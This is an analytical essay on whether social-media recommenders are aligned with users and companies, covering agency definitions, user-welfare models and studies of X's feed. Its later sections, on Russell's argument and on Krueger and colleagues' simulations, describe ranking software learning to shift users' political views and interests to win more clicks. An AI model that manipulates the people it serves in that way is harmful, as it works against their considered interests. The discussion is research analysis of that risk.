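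Facebook's employees had a purpose other than engagement when they began to penalize posts that users consider bad for the world. When a test showed that the penalty reduced sessions, they weakened it until sessions no longer fell. Someone who read only the final code would see a mild penalty and could not tell that a stronger one had failed a test. A published list of weights also omits the measure that managers used to choose them.

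The feed is equally good or bad for users wherever an observer draws the boundary, but including the company affects predictions about what happens after a change to the ranker. Suppose a company lowers the weight on replies because rewarding replies also rewards quarrels. From the code alone, an observer would expect the ranker to show fewer quarrels. But if managers still choose weights by their effect on the number of sessions, and quarrels bring people back to the app, later tests may favour a higher weight on another reaction that quarrels also produce.

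### When the loop counts as an agent

People often speak of companies as having goals, but whether a company and its ranker form one agent depends on the definition of an agent. Korinek and Balwit's is permissive, counting an entity as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. They apply it to businesses, universities and governments as well as to people and software. A driver approaching a crossing can predict a pedestrian's behavior better by assuming the person wants to cross than by studying their leg movements. Similarly, an outsider who assumes a platform wants to protect its sessions can predict which feed changes it will reject without knowing who took part in the decision.

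Whether it is useful to treat something as an agent depends on the purpose, as Korinek and Balwit accept. A robot may count as an agent while it works and as a piece of metal when someone scraps it. A journalist who wants to know why one proposal failed may learn more from the people involved than from attributing a goal to the whole company.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes to what it does. A firm passes because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

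Their worked example is a mouse that can go left or right on slippery ice, with a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If an experimenter lowers this chance to 10% and gives the mouse time to learn, it starts going left. The method also separates goals from means. The experimenter cuts a variable's onward effects and checks whether the mouse still adapts to changes in that variable. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to more slippery ice, so position is only a means. Getting the cheese is the goal, because the mouse would still adapt to where the cheese was even if eating it led to nothing else.

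On Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether something counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. A thermostat alone does not count, because it would not change its behaviour if the heater began to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together do count. Similarly, a trained policy generally does not count once its developers freeze it, but the training process does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, uses a looser definition in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He counts anything that perceives and acts as an agent, including thermostats and corporations, so a frozen ranker qualifies even without the process that created it.

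The causal test's answer for a recommender depends on the system boundary. The table shows whether each system would change its policy after a lasting change in the world.

| Change in the world | Frozen ranker | Ranker with regular retraining | Ranker, retraining and company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users stop replying to angry posts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advertisers pay less to reach people who read angry posts | No | No | Yes |
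| Angry posts do more harm to outsiders, at no cost to the company | No | No | Depends on the company |

In the top row, a frozen ranker might still show different posts, because each user's recent history is among its inputs. But the test concerns the rule that turns histories into rankings, which stays the same. In the middle row, users react to posts as before, so retraining gives the model nothing new to learn. Only people who watch the company's income would respond, by changing the weights. So if the goal in question is profit, the company and ranker together pursue it, but the ranker by itself does not.

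The bottom row separates the two versions of Mark, since a dismayed Mark would change his model and an indifferent one would not. Nobody can run that experiment cleanly on a real company, because harm to outsiders usually brings bad publicity or the threat of regulation. Facebook's test is a partial substitute. The company changed what it did when it learned that strong demotion reduced sessions, so its policy depended on sessions. It had also acted on its survey about what was bad for the world, as long as sessions held up. Sessions worked like a limit on its other aims, which is a more complicated goal than maximising engagement.

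The judgment can also depend on where the boundary is drawn within the software. Everitt and others proposed that a recommender maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, arguing that it would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model's predictions, and so the recommender's policy. A system that includes the data collection therefore adapts to how it influences people.

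*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test on similar grounds. The method requires the analyst to separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule by which it decides. Kenton and colleagues leave open what makes something a mechanism, and the test can fail to identify an agent when the same situation is drawn without mechanism variables. The 2024 paper adds that the method is theoretical and nobody can apply it in practice. The original paper offers a partial answer by treating a change to a mechanism as one that lasts long enough for the system to learn about it. That fits companies fairly well, since a permanent fall in advertising prices calls for new weights and one bad afternoon does not. But the analyst must still decide how long is long enough, so the test still depends on the observer's choice of frame.

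### Corporations compared with misaligned machines

If a company and its software can form one agent, that agent may have goals that clash with other people's. In *Emergences*, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2019) argued that people who fear a future superintelligence overlook the ones that already exist, corporations and states. These are more powerful than any individual in some respects, though weaker in others, and they develop goals that don't quite match those of their founders, shareholders, employees or customers. His example from social media is Facebook, where conspiracy theory groups flourished. In his view, nobody there, including Zuckerberg, decided on this, and it emerged from the business model.

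Hillis thinks information technology has played a large part in this. Older companies struggled to stay coordinated as they grew, and their employees could ignore a rule that seemed senseless or unkind in a particular case. As companies write their policies into software, staff lose this freedom and may be unable to solve a customer's problem even if they want to. A recommender is an extreme case, because no employee checks an individual user's feed before the user sees it.

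Hillis also offers a theoretical reason why nobody fully controls a large corporation. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems, which he words as requiring a controller to have as many states as the thing it controls. No individual can match the complexity of a corporation. But this proves less than he suggests, since a person can control one aspect of a system without controlling all of it. A driver can steer a car without managing everything that happens in the engine, and an owner could insist on a different measure for A/B tests without understanding the ranking model.

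Russell has made a similar comparison with the fossil fuel industry. In a Financial Times column by John Thornhill, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he described the industry as "a machine that has human components". He said that society had given it the fixed objective of maximising profit and that it had outwitted the rest of humanity. He thinks shareholder capitalism has a badly chosen objective because it tells corporations to maximise returns and leaves out other things people want, such as a healthy environment. He makes the same criticism of AI design, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective that omits much of what people care about. In his own essay, he credits Hillis with the analogy between uncontrollable AI systems and uncontrollable corporations.

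For recommenders, the comparison suggests that the same fault can occur at several levels. Engineers have the ranker optimize engagement as a proxy for what the company wants, and shareholders may have the company pursue profit as a proxy for the good it does. Correcting the ranker's proxy would then bring the ranker closer to the company's goals, but would not bring the company any closer to everyone else's.

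### Objections to the comparison

At the meeting where Hillis spoke, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that industrialisation had produced many large corporations and states while people, on average, became healthier and better able to achieve their own goals. She saw no reason in principle why corporations' goals had to conflict with individuals' goals. Hillis answered that it depended on the balance of power, and conjectured that technology may now be helping corporations more than it helps the individuals who try to influence them. Gopnik's point counts against any claim that corporations are misaligned by nature, but an average over two centuries is weak evidence about a particular product.

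Another objection is that companies consist of people who disagree. Roose and colleagues found idealists and pragmatists in open conflict at Facebook, where more than 1,500 employees belonged to an internal group called "Take Action". In a November 2020 staff survey, about half thought the company was good for the world, down from roughly three quarters earlier that year. Managers' reasons differed as well. According to people familiar with the discussions, policy executives blocked or narrowed two proposals because the changes would have affected right-wing publishers most, a political concern that has little to do with sessions. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of that work, disputed this account.

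A group can act consistently even when its members disagree. Korinek and Balwit observe that individual people also have conflicting aims, and few would deny that people are agents. It makes sense to attribute a goal to a company when the goal describes the pattern of its decisions better than a list of the people involved does. The leaked files suggest such a pattern at Facebook around 2020, with engagement usually taking priority. They don't establish it for other platforms, and where results depend on which executive is responsible, attributing a goal to the company explains little.

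Defenders of companies can also point out that companies answer to law and markets, unlike a machine with a fixed objective. Korinek and Balwit make a related point that society permits competition that harms rival firms, as long as it benefits consumers and stays within the law, so a company that damages a competitor in this way is not socially misaligned. A company that answers to others is still an agent, since a firm that changes its behaviour to avoid a fine clearly passes Kenton and colleagues' test. The objection is stronger against calling the company "misaligned", because if courts, customers and advertisers made every harm expensive, a company maximising profit would avoid causing harm.

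The browser experiment gives some reason to doubt that markets do this for toxic posts. People with the filter spent 22% more time on other sites, mostly other social media, so a platform that cleans up its feed may lose business to competitors that don't. Their own posts also became less toxic, a benefit to readers that nobody pays the platform for. Heavier use also doesn't show that customers are satisfied. In a separate survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet people seemed to want more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones, though this difference didn't appear for merely profane posts.

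Pressure from advertisers may be weak too. Many worried about their brands after Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the average price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023. By 2024 it had risen to $2.23. Prices have many causes, and the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

The remaining objection is to the word "misaligned". If a platform earns more by keeping people online longer than they would like, its interests conflict with theirs, and economists have long studied such conflicts. Calling the company misaligned may add only the suggestion that it has malfunctioned, which is wrong if the company was never meant to put its users first.

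Korinek and Balwit would accept part of this, since they see a deep equivalence between alignment and the economists' principal-agent problem. An employer offers a bonus because he cannot rewrite an employee's dislike of hard work, whereas a programmer can often change the goal itself. Russell notes that a machine, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. A company with a recommender contains both machines and employees, so describing it simply as a machine hides the people who profit from its choices and could choose differently. When someone gains at users' expense, "conflict of interest" is usually the more informative description because it identifies who gains.

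Conflict of interest is a weaker explanation where nobody in particular gains. In the example of the company that loses users a little faster, the new weights leave both the company and its tired users worse off, so a conflict between the two cannot explain why the company ships them. It ships them because the loop selects for a measure that no longer matches what the company wants, which is the kind of failure the alignment literature describes. If managers' bonuses depended on this year's income, however, the managers and the owners would have a conflict of interest.

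## The user as principal: clicks, stated values and considered judgement

A single user can want incompatible things, such as to keep scrolling and to get to bed on time. So even when the user is the only principal, whether a recommender counts as aligned depends on which of these wants it is judged against.

Revealed preferences are what people's choices imply they want. By this standard, someone who watches a video to the end wanted to see it. Stated preferences are what people say they want, in a survey or through a setting. Considered judgement is what they would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter over.

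Suppose Ana spends 40 minutes arguing about politics on X. Judged by her revealed preferences, the feed served her well. The next day she says in a survey that she wants no politics in her feed. If she thought about it longer, she might decide she does want to know what the other side thinks, but for ten minutes and from calmer people. X can record the 40 minutes automatically, but it has to run a survey to get her stated preference. Nobody can directly observe what she would conclude after reflection, so researchers have to model it or estimate it from what people say.

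### Two selves in one user

In the model by Besbes and colleagues, users lose out because the platform pursues engagement and is impatient. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe how a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still make them worse off, because it infers what they want from what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could be much more confident that the guest wanted more.

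Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, which they call system 1 and system 2. The user reads items one after another. With probability p, which they call the content's moreishness, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. It gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and the probability that it still wants more after each item is q, the content's span. Reading each item also means giving up W, the value of what the user could have done with the time.

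A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self gains v − W per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, it has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

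A user who expects negative welfare from a visit does not open the app. The table compares three feeds, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| More moreish | 0.900 | 0.75 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Greater span | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |

Both changes lengthen the session by 30%. Making the feed more moreish cuts welfare by 60%, while increasing its span raises welfare by 30%. The two changes would look equally good in an A/B test that measured only session length.

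As the operator makes the feed more moreish, the user reads 14 items at p = 0.8, with a welfare of 1, and 15 items at p = 0.833, with a welfare of 0. Beyond that point the user stops visiting, so the operator sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to explain why some people use a platform heavily and then quit "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare.

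Removing all moreishness would often be a mistake too, because enjoyable items tend to be moreish. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Increasing p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from 10 items to 11 and raises welfare from 5 to 6, so engagement is a good guide to welfare over this range. After that, welfare falls while sessions keep getting longer, until at p = 0.896 the user reads almost 19 items and gains nothing.

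The feed that produces the longest sessions can also be bad for users when the impulsive self plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a tap might watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the feed that maximises engagement gives the user less welfare than the best feed, it is either more moreish than the best feed or has greater span and less value per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

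Widening the system boundary does not solve this problem alone. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed only for the user's benefit, but learned only from the user's behaviour, would make the same mistake as the platform. It would need other information, such as how satisfied people say they are after a session. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. The plug-in could also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the table, users of the more moreish feed want 10 items but read 13, and the three extra items show how moreish it is. Minimising this regretted use would be a poor goal, because it could be achieved by keeping people from opening the app at all. When v rises with p, the best feed for the user includes one regretted item per session.

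The model assumes that the user's welfare is the reflective self's welfare, so the impulsive self's enjoyment does not count. One good reason to favour the reflective self is that it considers the whole session and what else the user could be doing, while the impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. But people can also be too strict with themselves and regret an evening of harmless fun. The model also assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth to them and that using the platform does not change their tastes.

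### What it costs users to steer the feed

Users can try to correct a feed by ignoring what they don't want to see more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models what this requires of them. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to open an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm infers each user's type from what they open and recommends whatever it predicts will keep them longest.

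In one of Shirali's examples, a user wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose she listens for 10 minutes when she opens a recommended song by the singer and 5 minutes when she opens calm music, but the singer is worth 8 to her and calm music 10. If she opens everything, the algorithm gets more listening time by always recommending the singer. To change this, she has to open the singer's songs less than half the time, so that recommending them yields less than 5 minutes on average. Each time she declines one, she gives up the 8 she would have gained.

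If enough users share her interests, the algorithm recommends calm music from the start, because it expects them to refuse the singer. If most users prefer the singer, she has to show that she is different. In this simple case one refusal is enough, since the singer's other listeners never refuse. It costs her 8 now and gains her 2 on each later recommendation. Over T recommendations, she gets 10(T − 1) if she refuses the first one and 8T if she never refuses, so refusing pays only when T is greater than 5. Shirali's general condition is that the user must plan over a horizon longer than

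value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

which is 10/(10 − 8) = 5 here. If the singer were worth 9 to her, the horizon would have to exceed 10, although she would also lose less by giving in. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead opens everything and forgoes the difference on every recommendation. The same algorithm can therefore end up aligned with patient users and misaligned with impatient ones.

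A button for signaling disinterest, such as X's "not interested" button, can shorten the required horizon if pressing it reduces the user's payoff only slightly. If it reduces her payoff by 0.5, the horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.25. This is because she can press the button and still open the singer's songs almost half the time, instead of giving them up entirely to communicate her preference.

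Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Real users are often unsure about their interests and the effect of their clicks, so steering the algorithm is probably harder for them than the model suggests. The same person may also want the singer on a free evening, when an algorithm that learned from their behaviour during the working day would recommend the wrong things.

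### How users rate what an engagement feed selects

The models show how engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how much they do on a particular platform. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what people said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets shuffled together and said for each tweet whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

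Overall, people rated the engagement feed's tweets slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Its political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.37. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform than chronological order did.

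Beating a chronological feed would not make the ranking aligned, since another available feed might be better. Milli and colleagues built one by taking each person's ten highest-rated tweets from the roughly twenty they had collected. This method guaranteed that the feed would rate at least as well as the others, so its content is more informative than its ratings. It had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

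A platform could not have delivered exactly this feed, because it would have had to predict people's ratings, with some error, before showing them the tweets. It could, though, choose from far more than twenty tweets. The sample was also younger (53% under 35, compared with 33%) and more Democratic (56%, compared with 43%) than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey.

Ratings of single tweets also don't capture the central problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. They come closer to measuring v, the value of an item, than p, the chance that it keeps someone reading for too long. A person could want every tweet in a feed and still regret spending an hour reading them.

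### How a feed compares with users' values

A rating someone gives a tweet in a few seconds may be far from their considered judgement. Epstein and colleagues used people's general values, which are a more lasting standard. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users and measured how important each of 19 values was to them. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds, and a language model scored the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post by a followed account more likely to reach "For You", an effect they call amplification.

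For each person, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the person's own values and those in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Posts by followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The average correlation between users' values and the values the ranker amplified was −0.150. The ranker tended to promote posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

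The table shows the correlations by party, along with those for the posts that users liked, reposted or replied to.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that "For You" amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the mismatch. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. At that weight, replies would have made up about two-thirds of the weighted total if all the other engagement had been likes (6.8 × 27 = 184, against 93 for likes). If a Democrat argues with posts she dislikes, the ranker could therefore show her more of them, and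 she could reply to those too.

The researchers did not test this explanation experimentally, and they had little data on replies. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with value labels, from 149 people. If 6.8% were replies, the figures in the bottom row of the table are based on about 65 replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the university where much of the work took place, overstates the result when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts matched people's values in both parties, and the correlation for replies was negative only among Democrats.

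A replication again found a clear partisan gap, with an amplification score of −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The evidence of misalignment is much stronger for Democrats, since the Republican score was close to zero both times and changed sign. Epstein told 404 Media that he did not know why the gap exists (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). There may be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats may be more inclined to respond to posts they disagree with. Another of the study's results fits the first explanation, since the posts that drew the most engagement across the platform expressed values closer to those of Republicans.

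X's feed has changed since 2024. In response to the study, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that angry replies had indeed led the ranker to show people more of the same. He said this stopped once X gave extra weight to likely replies to friends, which cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the correlations describe a ranker that X no longer uses. But under the main weights X published in August 2026, a reply still counts ten times as much as a like.

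The amplification scores cover only posts by accounts that users had chosen to follow, so they leave out the strangers' posts that make up much of "For You". People may also hold a value without wanting to read about it. A nurse who ranks caring first, for example, may open X to read about football. A negative correlation therefore shows that the feed's priorities differ from the user's priorities in life, but not that the user would choose a different feed.

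### Letting users rank by value

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users weight the same 19 values themselves, with a slider for each value that runs from −1 to 1. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the tool sorts the posts by the weighted sum of these scores. X's ranker also uses a weighted sum, but it adds up predicted reactions instead of value scores, and users don't control its weights.

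Suppose Ana sets caring to 1, power to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about neighbours who helped after a flood, with scores of 5 for caring and 0 for power, gets 5. A post in which a politician boasts of crushing a rival, with scores of 1 and 6, gets 1 − 3 = −2 and drops towards the bottom of her feed.

To test whether users could recognise such rankings, the researchers showed 141 people two unlabelled versions of their own X feed side by side. One kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by a value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. People identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and watched the feed change. They later recognised their own ranking 63.4% of the time overall, with a rate of 72.6% for those who had moved one slider and 61.5% for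 those who had moved more than one.

That rate of 63.4% is better than chance but not very high. If people either recognise their feed or guess, it means they recognised it in about 27% of trials and guessed right in half of the rest. The corresponding recognition rate in the first experiment is 52%. With several values in play, users may find it hard to tell whether a feed is following their instructions, which would also make it hard to hold an operator to them. The results were similar when the researchers replaced X's order with a random one, so people were not just spotting the feed they were used to.

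Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average rank correlation between their feed and X's was 0.06. This measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of post pairs that the two feeds put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.06 means that the feeds ordered 53% of pairs the same way and 47% the opposite way, so X's order was almost no guide to the order that people's own settings produced. But individual results ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, and X's order suited some people's settings quite well.

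The tool re-ranked about 210 posts that X had already picked for each person. X may have done better at choosing those posts from everything on the platform than at ordering them, so the low average does not mean that its whole selection was unrelated to what people wanted.

The sliders also help to interpret Epstein and colleagues' results. People's settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average), so their general values were a real but imperfect guide to what they wanted from a feed.

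Setting a slider, seeing what it does and adjusting it is closer to considered judgement than rating a tweet. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people which feed matched their settings, not which they would rather read, and each person used the tool in only one session. The experiments show that users can express wishes that X's ranking does not follow, but not whether a feed that followed them would make anyone better off over a month.

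### Whether people mean what they say

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers. Answers can predict behaviour poorly, and people may say what makes them look good or what they think the researcher wants to hear. A questionnaire about values seems especially prone to this, since few people like to admit that they care more about power than kindness.

However, flattery is unlikely to explain all the results. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by people's ratings, hostility towards the reader's own political side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People trying to appear fair-minded would have rejected both. In Epstein and colleagues' data, the accounts people followed and the posts they liked also matched their stated values. So did their reposts, though reposts are public and may also be for show.

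Another way to test stated preferences is to act on them and ask people how they feel afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared, in an experiment, recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose items that matched their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But with the ideal recommendations, they felt better off, felt their time had been better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

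The experiment supports using ideal preferences, but it also shows that "welfare" can mean more than one thing. A recommender based on actual preferences does better when welfare is measured by enjoyment, but worse when it is measured by how people judge their time afterwards. A sceptic could add that people also flatter themselves when they report that an hour was well spent.

### Clicks as evidence of what people want

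Clicks, too, are evidence of what users want. In Milli and colleagues' study, people on average rated the tweets chosen by engagement ranking slightly higher than the newest tweets, so past clicks had helped to find tweets they wanted. Behaviour can also reveal interests that people would not think to mention in a survey.

Following an account and liking a post are also behaviour, and they agreed with users' stated values far better than replying did. A good part of the dispute over whether to use clicks or stated values is therefore about which clicks to count and how heavily. Even replies are ambiguous, since a Democrat who corrects a false claim about vaccines may be glad, on reflection, that the post reached her. The post would still count as a mismatch with her values because the measure doesn't account for why she replied.

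Operators can use both kinds of evidence. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that doing so can help to keep users. Engagement still dominates, partly because survey answers are scarce and harder to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of survey answers to check how far to trust engagement. If changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, the operator can rely on its plentiful behavioural data, but if satisfaction falls, it should give engagement less weight.

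### Whether ranking by values narrows the feed

A feed that gives people what they ask for may show them less that challenges them. In Milli and colleagues' re-ranked feed, the fall in partisan tweets came almost entirely from showing users fewer tweets from the other political side. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" are a real danger of building feeds around people's values.

The narrowing may be avoidable. Many tweets in Milli and colleagues' experiment had the same rating, and the original re-ranking broke these ties at random. When the researchers broke them in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed contained much less of that hostility and did not show people more from their own side. In an article republished by Stuff, members of the team behind the X study propose showing people posts that appeal across party lines and also fit the reader's own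 values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest limiting the sliders so that nobody could set a value far outside the range usual among other users.

If the user is the only principal, a narrower feed is not bad in itself. If Ana decides on reflection that she wants to hear from the other side, a feed that shuts it out fails her even if it follows her sliders exactly, because the sliders gave her no way to ask for variety. Epstein guesses that many people do want variety, though he says he has no data and accepts that the 19 values may not capture that wish. But if Ana would still prefer the narrow feed after thinking it over, limits on her sliders would make the recommender less aligned with her and could be justified only by their benefits to other people.

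## When the recommender changes the user: Russell's argument

The models by Besbes and colleagues and by Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's tastes stay the same however long they use a platform. Stuart Russell drops this assumption in his argument about social media. If a recommender can change people's tastes, it can gain clicks that way as well as by finding items they already like.

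Russell made the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and has often returned to it. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from his own research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Around the same time, he explained the argument in a World Economic Forum podcast interview. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* contains a shorter version.

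### The argument in steps

The operator sets the software's objective as clicks or a similar measure, such as time on the platform. In Russell's account, the objective covers the long run, so the software chooses items for their effect on all later clicks as well as the next one.

The software represents each person as a click history, a record of perhaps the last thousand items it showed them and whether they clicked on each. What people see today affects what they will click on tomorrow, so their minds are part of the environment the software acts on, much as the position of the pieces is for a chess program. Russell thinks predictable people click the most, and in his book he adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Software that learns which sequences of items bring the most clicks will therefore learn sequences that push people towards such views.

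A user's predictability matters because the ranker chooses what to show. Suppose a moderate clicks on half of all political posts from either side, while a partisan clicks on 80% of posts from one side and 10% from the other. If the ranker shows both sides equally, the partisan clicks on 45% of posts and the moderate on 50%. But once the ranker has learned which side the partisan is on, it can show only that side's posts, and the partisan will click on 80% of them. Predictability alone is not enough, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing.

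This can happen without anyone intending it. Russell told the World Economic Forum that the software does not know people exist, and that he was willing to believe the companies had not planned to polarise anyone. But when an algorithm brings in a lot of money, there is pressure to leave it alone. He also accepts that one item changes a person very little, but he worries about the effect of hundreds of small nudges a day over many days.

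### When steering pays

In this invented example, a moderate user clicks 0.5 times per visit on average. The ranker can steer her towards a partisan position by showing her posts she likes less at first. For five visits she clicks only 0.4 times, and from then on she clicks 0.8 times. Over N visits, where N is at least 5, steering brings

5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (N − 5) = 0.8N − 2

clicks, compared with 0.5N if the ranker leaves her as she is.

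| Visits counted | Clicks without steering | Clicks with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 14.0 |

Steering gives a higher total from the seventh visit onward. A ranker that optimizes one visit at a time compares 0.4 with 0.5 every time and never steers. If the ranker instead counts all future visits but gives each one d times the weight of the one before, steering gives the higher weighted total when d⁵ is greater than 1/4, so d must be above about 0.76.

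In the model by Besbes and colleagues, a patient platform gives up some early clicks to find out what people like, and it serves its users better than an impatient one. In Russell's argument, patience makes it worthwhile for the platform to give up early clicks to change what people like.

The example assumes that steering works. If it works on only a share p of users and the rest go back to 0.5 clicks per visit after five wasted visits, the average total over ten visits is 4.5 + 1.5p clicks, which beats 5.0 only when p is above one third. A sceptic could also argue that changing someone's politics is much harder than finding posts that suit them better as they are. A ranker that raised the moderate's clicks to 0.6 per visit through better matching would also get 6.0 over ten visits. But a ranker could do both, and steering may become more attractive once the easy improvements in matching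 run out.

### How a company can supply the incentive

The ranker that X published in January 2026 estimates how a user will react to the post it is scoring. It resembles the ranker with a one-visit horizon, so Russell's description of software that plans for long-term clicks does not fit it. But the company's A/B tests can measure effects over a much longer period.

Suppose engineers compare two short-sighted versions, and one happens to show slightly more partisan posts, enough to convert the moderate in five visits. In a five-visit test, the more partisan version gets 2.0 clicks and the other gets 2.5, so the company drops the more partisan one. In a ten-visit test, it gets 6.0 clicks against 5.0, so the company ships it. Neither version contains a plan to change anyone. Longer tests would have helped the company that was losing users a little faster than it noticed, but here a longer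 test selects the version that changes the user.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this effect in small simulations. They call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve a system's results but the training method gives the system no way to learn it. In one test, a simple learning program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Because training rewarded the program only for the current round, it should never have learned to cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did.

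The researchers then added an outer loop, which ran many programs side by side and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards were unchanged and each program still trained on one round at a time. The outer loop had favoured programs whose actions happened to reduce their immediate reward but increase their later rewards.

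Another of their simulations was a toy news service. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. The outer loop improved the software's predictions of what people would click on, but also made their interests drift faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused less change when accuracy was below 60% and more change only above that level. This suggests that software has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit its effect on people's interests.

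Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their simulated news service, so it cannot show how much real readers change. Their outer loop also selects far more aggressively than a company that tests a few versions a month. They tried to remove the incentive by moving each program between copies of the environment, so that it would not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

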